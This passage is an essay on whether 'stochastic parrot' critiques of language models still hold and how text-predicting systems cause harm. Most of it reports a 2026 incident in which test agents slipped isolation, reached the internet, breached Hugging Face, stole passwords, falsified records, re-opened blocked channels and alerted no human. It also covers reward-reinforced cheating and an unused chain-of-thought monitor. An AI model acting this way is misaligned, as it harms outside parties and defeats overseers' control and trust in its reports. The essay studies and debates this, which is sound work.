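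Bender's other arguments in the lecture don't depend on chatbots being wrong often. She says that a chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time, presumably because people will stop checking it. She also thinks that even a chatbot that was always right would be a bad way to find information, because users would no longer compare sources and refine their questions. Better models strengthen the first argument and don't affect the second.

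The table below lists the predictions people could reasonably draw from each claim. The critics made some of these, and others come from how readers commonly understood the comparisons.

| Claim | What it led one to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A system trained only on text can't do sums (Bender and Koller, 2020) | Larger models would still fail at simple addition | GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly the same year |
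| Models stitch together pieces of their training text (2021) | Output made of old material, with no new results | Models reuse a good deal of wording, but also write proofs that pass a computer check; how many are new is not yet known |
| Their text is not grounded in any model of the world (2021) | Nothing inside the network that tracks what the text describes | Researchers found such structures, some accurate and some full of errors |
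| Models favour likely text (McCoy and colleagues, 2023) | More errors when the right answer is improbable or the task is rare | Correct for GPT-4, and still partly correct for o1 |
| Errors build up with every token (LeCun, 2023) | Long answers would almost always be wrong | Models in early 2025 failed at long puzzles; later ones carry out much longer procedures |
| A chatbot is a blurry copy of the web (Chiang, 2023) | No exact quotations, and output too poor to train on | Some models can reproduce whole books, and developers train on model output that they have checked |
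| Correct output is just by chance (Bender, 2024) | No steady improvement on answers that are hard to guess | About 5 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, and 97.6 per cent on a corrected set in September 2026 |
| Models have no communicative intent (2021) | Nothing that a test of ability could show | Still disputed |

McCoy and colleagues made the most successful prediction in the table, and they did not say that any task was impossible. Most predictions of what models could never do have failed, some within months.

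### The model or the whole system

Critics could credit these results to the whole system, of which the language model is only a part. A computer checks the proofs in Lean, and a better harness raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. Mitchell already applies the phrase "stochastic parrot" only to the language model itself, so she could accept every result in the table and still use the phrase.

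This is right about the checkers, since the training would not work without them. But R1-Zero answered the AIME questions without one, just as a student who has learned from a teacher's corrections can pass an exam without the teacher's help. And someone deciding whether to rely on a system, or whether it could replace a worker, needs to know what the whole system can do.

Critics can also say the image was never meant to predict anything, which is close to Bender's present view. But then it can't support the advice in her lecture's title, because whether to get answers from a chatbot depends on how often the answers are right and whether users can trace their sources.

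Eryk Salvaggio has tried to adapt the parrot metaphor to agents. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (February 2026), he writes that agentic systems "stack these parrots into interacting outputs", and he calls the result a stochastic flock. He compares it to high-speed share-trading programs, which react to one another faster than anyone can follow. Making Science Public's blog post *Stochastic flock* (2026) describes the new metaphor as even more baffling at first than the parrot.

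Salvaggio grants that agents can rewrite a program until it works, and he warns fellow critics that jokes about chatbots' mistakes do not reflect most users' everyday experience. But he worries about software that people produce faster than anyone can review it. He imagines a small town whose program for scheduling rubbish collection sends residents' requests to a spreadsheet that it deletes every night. Each part may have passed its tests, and nobody notices the fault until the rubbish piles up.

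The flock is a good image for that kind of failure because it draws attention to how the parts interact. It is less useful for explaining why agents succeed. When an agent's program fails a test, the error message comes from a computer that ran the program, and a flock of parrots has no equivalent.

Salvaggio has since doubted the flock as well. In a later post on Cybernetic Forests, he describes defending the phrase "stochastic parrot" to a room of agent designers in San Francisco and realising that many listeners stop paying attention once they hear it. He also wondered whether his extension still made sense after Mitchell wrote that AI systems are not stochastic parrots. Bender told him that hostility to the phrase was "not unrelated to misogyny", and he agreed. She also objected to his opening sentence, "AI technology is advancing", and asked what he thought these systems could do that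 she and her co-authors had denied. He answered that they produce text, code or images, and that this is sometimes what people asked for.

His main argument, which doesn't rely on either bird comparison, is that the serious criticisms of language models, about labour, energy, bias and accountability, never depended on the models being useless. Systems that didn't work, he says, "would pose no threat to labor". A critic who accepts this can stop defending predictions about what models will never do. But if the models work, critics also lose one reason for calling other threats hype.

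## If a model only predicts text, is it less dangerous?

A critic can accept that language models are useful and still think a system that understands nothing can't be seriously dangerous. Whether that follows depends on how the harm happens. Fluent text may mislead people, people may use a system to do harm, or the system itself may act against its instructions.

### Three routes to harm

A model can mislead people without understanding anything. Suppose a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose of a child's medicine. The answer is dangerous because it looks right, and a model that doesn't understand medicine is more likely to give it. For this kind of harm, a lack of understanding is a reason for more concern, as "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued in 2021.

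A person who misuses a model supplies the aim. A swindler who wants a thousand letters in the style of a bank only needs letters that customers will believe. A sceptical comparison is reassuring here only if it implies that the letters won't work, and that is a claim about ability, which people can test. Safeguards against misuse don't depend on whether the model understands text either. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Ella Markianos points out that a company can suspend the account of someone who misuses its model. Suspending accounts can't prevent misuse once the company has released the model's parameters for anyone to download.

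The third route, on which the system acts against its instructions, is the one Bender and Hanna called a fantasy. A single harmful act might be an accident, which requires neither understanding nor goals. But for a lasting loss of control, the system has to keep heading for some result when people get in its way. Chess programs already behave like this within a game. If you block one attack, they will look for another. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used them to argue that we can often predict a machine best by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. We can do this without thinking that a chess program longs to win. People may disagree about whether the program has a goal, but it is harmless either way because it can only move chess pieces.

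### When text becomes a command

Suppose a company gives a model access to a server and asks it to free some disk space. The model writes a command that deletes a folder called "backups", and an ordinary program carries it out. The damage already done is the same whether or not the model wanted anything, just as it would be if an employee had typed the command out of malice or by mistake.

Whether the model only predicts text may affect what happens next. The company restores the folder, locks it, and tries to work out why the model deleted it. The deletion may have been a slip, in which the random draw picked an unlikely token. Slips can still be a problem on a large scale: if one command in 10,000 is a destructive slip, and 1,200 copies of the model run 100 commands each, we should expect 12 of them. But a slip wouldn't lead the model to look for a way round the lock. Alternatively, the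 model may have been continuing a pattern, since people often delete old backups when a disk is full. In that case, a clearer instruction would probably stop it.

The third possibility is that training has rewarded the model for whatever frees space. If the folder is locked, the model may remove the lock or delete the customer records instead. "It wants to free space" is a convenient summary of this pattern. The company can test that summary by locking the folder and watching what the model does, without first deciding whether the model understands what a backup is.

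### Playing a role

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe such behaviour without crediting the model with wishes of its own. They argue that a chatbot plays a character suggested by its instructions and the conversation so far, and continues the text as that character would.

They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. A person who thinks of an object for you to guess has chosen one before the first question. A chatbot need not have done so. If you ask it to reveal the object and then have it generate the answer again, it may name a different object, and both may fit all its earlier replies. Shanahan and his co-authors say that the model keeps many possible characters open, and that each new piece of text rules some of them out. (Chiang's 2026 argument that a chatbot is no more conscious than a fictional Julius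 Caesar relies on a similar idea.)

On this view, a chatbot that writes "please don't switch me off" gives us little reason to think it is afraid. But that doesn't make the system safe. Shanahan and his co-authors point out that if a chatbot can send emails or use a bank account, a victim who has sent it money is no better off for learning that it was only playing a role. They also note that the training text contains many stories about machines that turn on people, so a model can play that role too.

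On the role-play account, a model's behaviour may change with its context, because new text can prompt it to play a different character. That could make the model easier to correct than one with a fixed aim, but could also make its good behaviour harder to guarantee. But the account dates from before developers trained reasoning models on a large scale. If training rewards a model for reaching a result in millions of different situations, the model may acquire tendencies that persist whatever character it plays.

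### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they bypassed both restrictions, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

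On 8 July an agent that was stuck on its task left a message where other agents could read it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent two staff to OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took passwords and some private data.

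Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the breach three days later, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR infers that they did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of the first message, agents had found a way to produce the hidden text without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to reject answers they hadn't obtained in the intended way. In fact, OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

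METR's investigators studied the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The table shows how many expressed each reason in their chains of thought. Most gave more than one.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
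| Looking for opportunities | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures are rough because AI agents did the classification and the investigators had no time to check it closely. A chain of thought may also leave out what influenced a model, as the experiments with hints in multiple-choice questions showed.

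Many agents recognised in their transcripts that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found that at most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Agents also falsified some records of their own actions, apparently to fool the scorer, since METR found very little reasoning about deceiving people.

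OpenAI quotes some agents that called the attack unethical and refused to take part. When one agent proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person.

### Goal-directed behaviour or human negligence?

The best evidence that the behaviour was directed at a result is how the agents responded to obstacles. They had been leaving one another messages since May, during training. On 5 July OpenAI's security team blocked one of the routes they had used, then rebuilt the affected system, which erased the messages. By 8 July, agents had found another way to communicate and to reach the internet. If the model in the locked-folder example were trying to free space by any available means, the company would similarly see it look for another way when one was blocked.

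Some agents deliberately risked failing their own test to collect information for the others. OpenAI says that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to gather access and passwords that might be useful to the group. An early account in July by Fortune (2026) said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task", but both claims look wrong given this behaviour.

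In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he thinks people who describe the incident as anything other than "a misaligned AI going rogue" are missing the point, though he grants that OpenAI may have botched the test environment and that in a sense the AI was only doing as it was told. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", as does one of the investigators in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom calls it the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching a level at which it may become catastrophically dangerous.

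Critics reply that calling a model "rogue" blames the wrong party. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, sums up the companies' message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. She calls talk of autonomy and intent a "convenient framing" because it absolves OpenAI of responsibility and makes its models seem extremely powerful. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the columnist Olson (2026) objects to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents as a civilisation, and argues that words such as "wanting" carry unstated assumptions about sentience.

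Eryk Salvaggio makes the critics' case in the most detail in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests. He says OpenAI turned off the models' safety mechanisms, gave them impossible tasks with no way to quit, and left them a way to reach the internet. He would call the models "off leash" instead of rogue. He also objects that "1,200 agents" suggests 1,200 independent systems when nearly all were copies of one model.

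Much of this agrees with OpenAI's own account, although some of it is too strong. OpenAI says it ran the tests with reduced safeguards, and that the agents used previously unknown flaws to get out. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, though this doesn't prove that all of them were impossible. The worst admission is that OpenAI had software that could monitor chains of thought but didn't run it on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. An internal team had also seen an agent using the message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

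No outsider has fully tested the charge of negligence. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR adds that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the subject critics most want to know about.

The two readings are compatible. The journalist Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, writes in Platformer that AI companies can be responsible for their models' behaviour even when they don't fully control it. If a zoo leaves a gate unlocked and a tiger walks out, the zoo is negligent and the tiger is still dangerous.

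The readings suggest different remedies. If the cause was only negligence, turning on the safeguards should be enough. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it used ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software. This supports the critics, but we would also expect it if the instructions set up a better-behaved character. However, the tests involved tens of thousands of agents, and just one agent started the message board. A tendency a hundred times weaker could still produce a few such agents in a test of that size.

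OpenAI also reports that some forms of cheating became more common during the training that contributed to the research model, and were then reinforced by it. The tendency therefore seems to have come partly from the rewards. The right opening instructions can suppress it, but a system that depends on them will sometimes run without them. OpenAI says it is now changing the training, for example by rewarding models that stop when a task is impossible.

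Salvaggio's explanation doesn't require the models to have minds. He says training has steered them to repeat the kinds of text that led to rewards in the past, so a company that trains a model to find security flaws should expect it to find them. That prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't make the models any less dangerous to Hugging Face. He acknowledges that what these systems do is worth worrying about, though he thinks crediting them with minds makes them seem much scarier than they are. His point about copies could add to the worry, because a fault in one model can appear in hundreds of agents at once.

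In a similar exchange, a reader told Newton that the model wasn't sentient and had merely been "trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Newton answered that if stories about dangerous machines can produce dangerous machines, we should be more worried. He added that a company whose data is being stolen probably won't care whether the thief is sentient.

### What survives of the case that risk is hype

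The argument that the warnings are hype assumed that language models have no understanding or goals, and that a system without them cannot escape human control. After July 2026 it is hard to hold both premises. Either OpenAI's agents had something that deserves to be called understanding or goals, which makes the first premise false, or a system without them was out of its makers' control for days, which makes the second false. Critics can fairly fault OpenAI for hardly trying to control the agents, but it did try to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and they got round its repairs within days.

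The critics also make points that don't depend on a comparison. They are right that AI companies have a commercial motive for making their products sound powerful. Some of Newton's readers called the incident a marketing stunt, but he rejects this because OpenAI lost control of its models and law enforcement became involved. He takes more seriously the suggestion that OpenAI benefits from presenting a security failure as proof of ability, but doubts the benefit outweighs the damage. The commercial motive is a good reason to check OpenAI's account, but it isn't evidence that the breach didn't happen.

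Harms that don't involve runaway agents, such as Robert Williams's wrongful arrest and the harm to workers who filter hateful content, are as serious as they were before the incident. But the incident makes it harder to contrast present harms with imaginary ones, because Hugging Face had to clean up a real intrusion.

The incident strengthens the case for making builders answer for their systems, as Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues on the stochastic parrots paper proposed in 2023. OpenAI chose the tasks, the safeguards and the level of supervision. A company that has to pay for what its agents do is also more likely to watch them.

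Showing that models are more than parrots doesn't establish that a catastrophe is coming. Kelsey Piper makes this point in The Argument, though she never wants to hear "stochastic parrot" again. She thinks there are reasons to believe that AI will never develop "the type of will that could become misaligned with humanity", and also reasons to call your congressman. One of her readers shares her frustration with the phrase, but complains that people now argue as if disproving it meant that superintelligence will arrive within ten years. The reader also asks whether she would give Claude a credit card and let it book her flights.

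Anyone arguing from the Hugging Face incident to a catastrophe would have to show that more capable models will keep this tendency, that safeguards won't catch up, and that the damage could become irreparable. The incident also provides some evidence against this. The agents misjudged the scorer, got in one another's way and gained no marks, and Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off their access. But the agents were trying to pass a test, which limited what they had reason to do. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.
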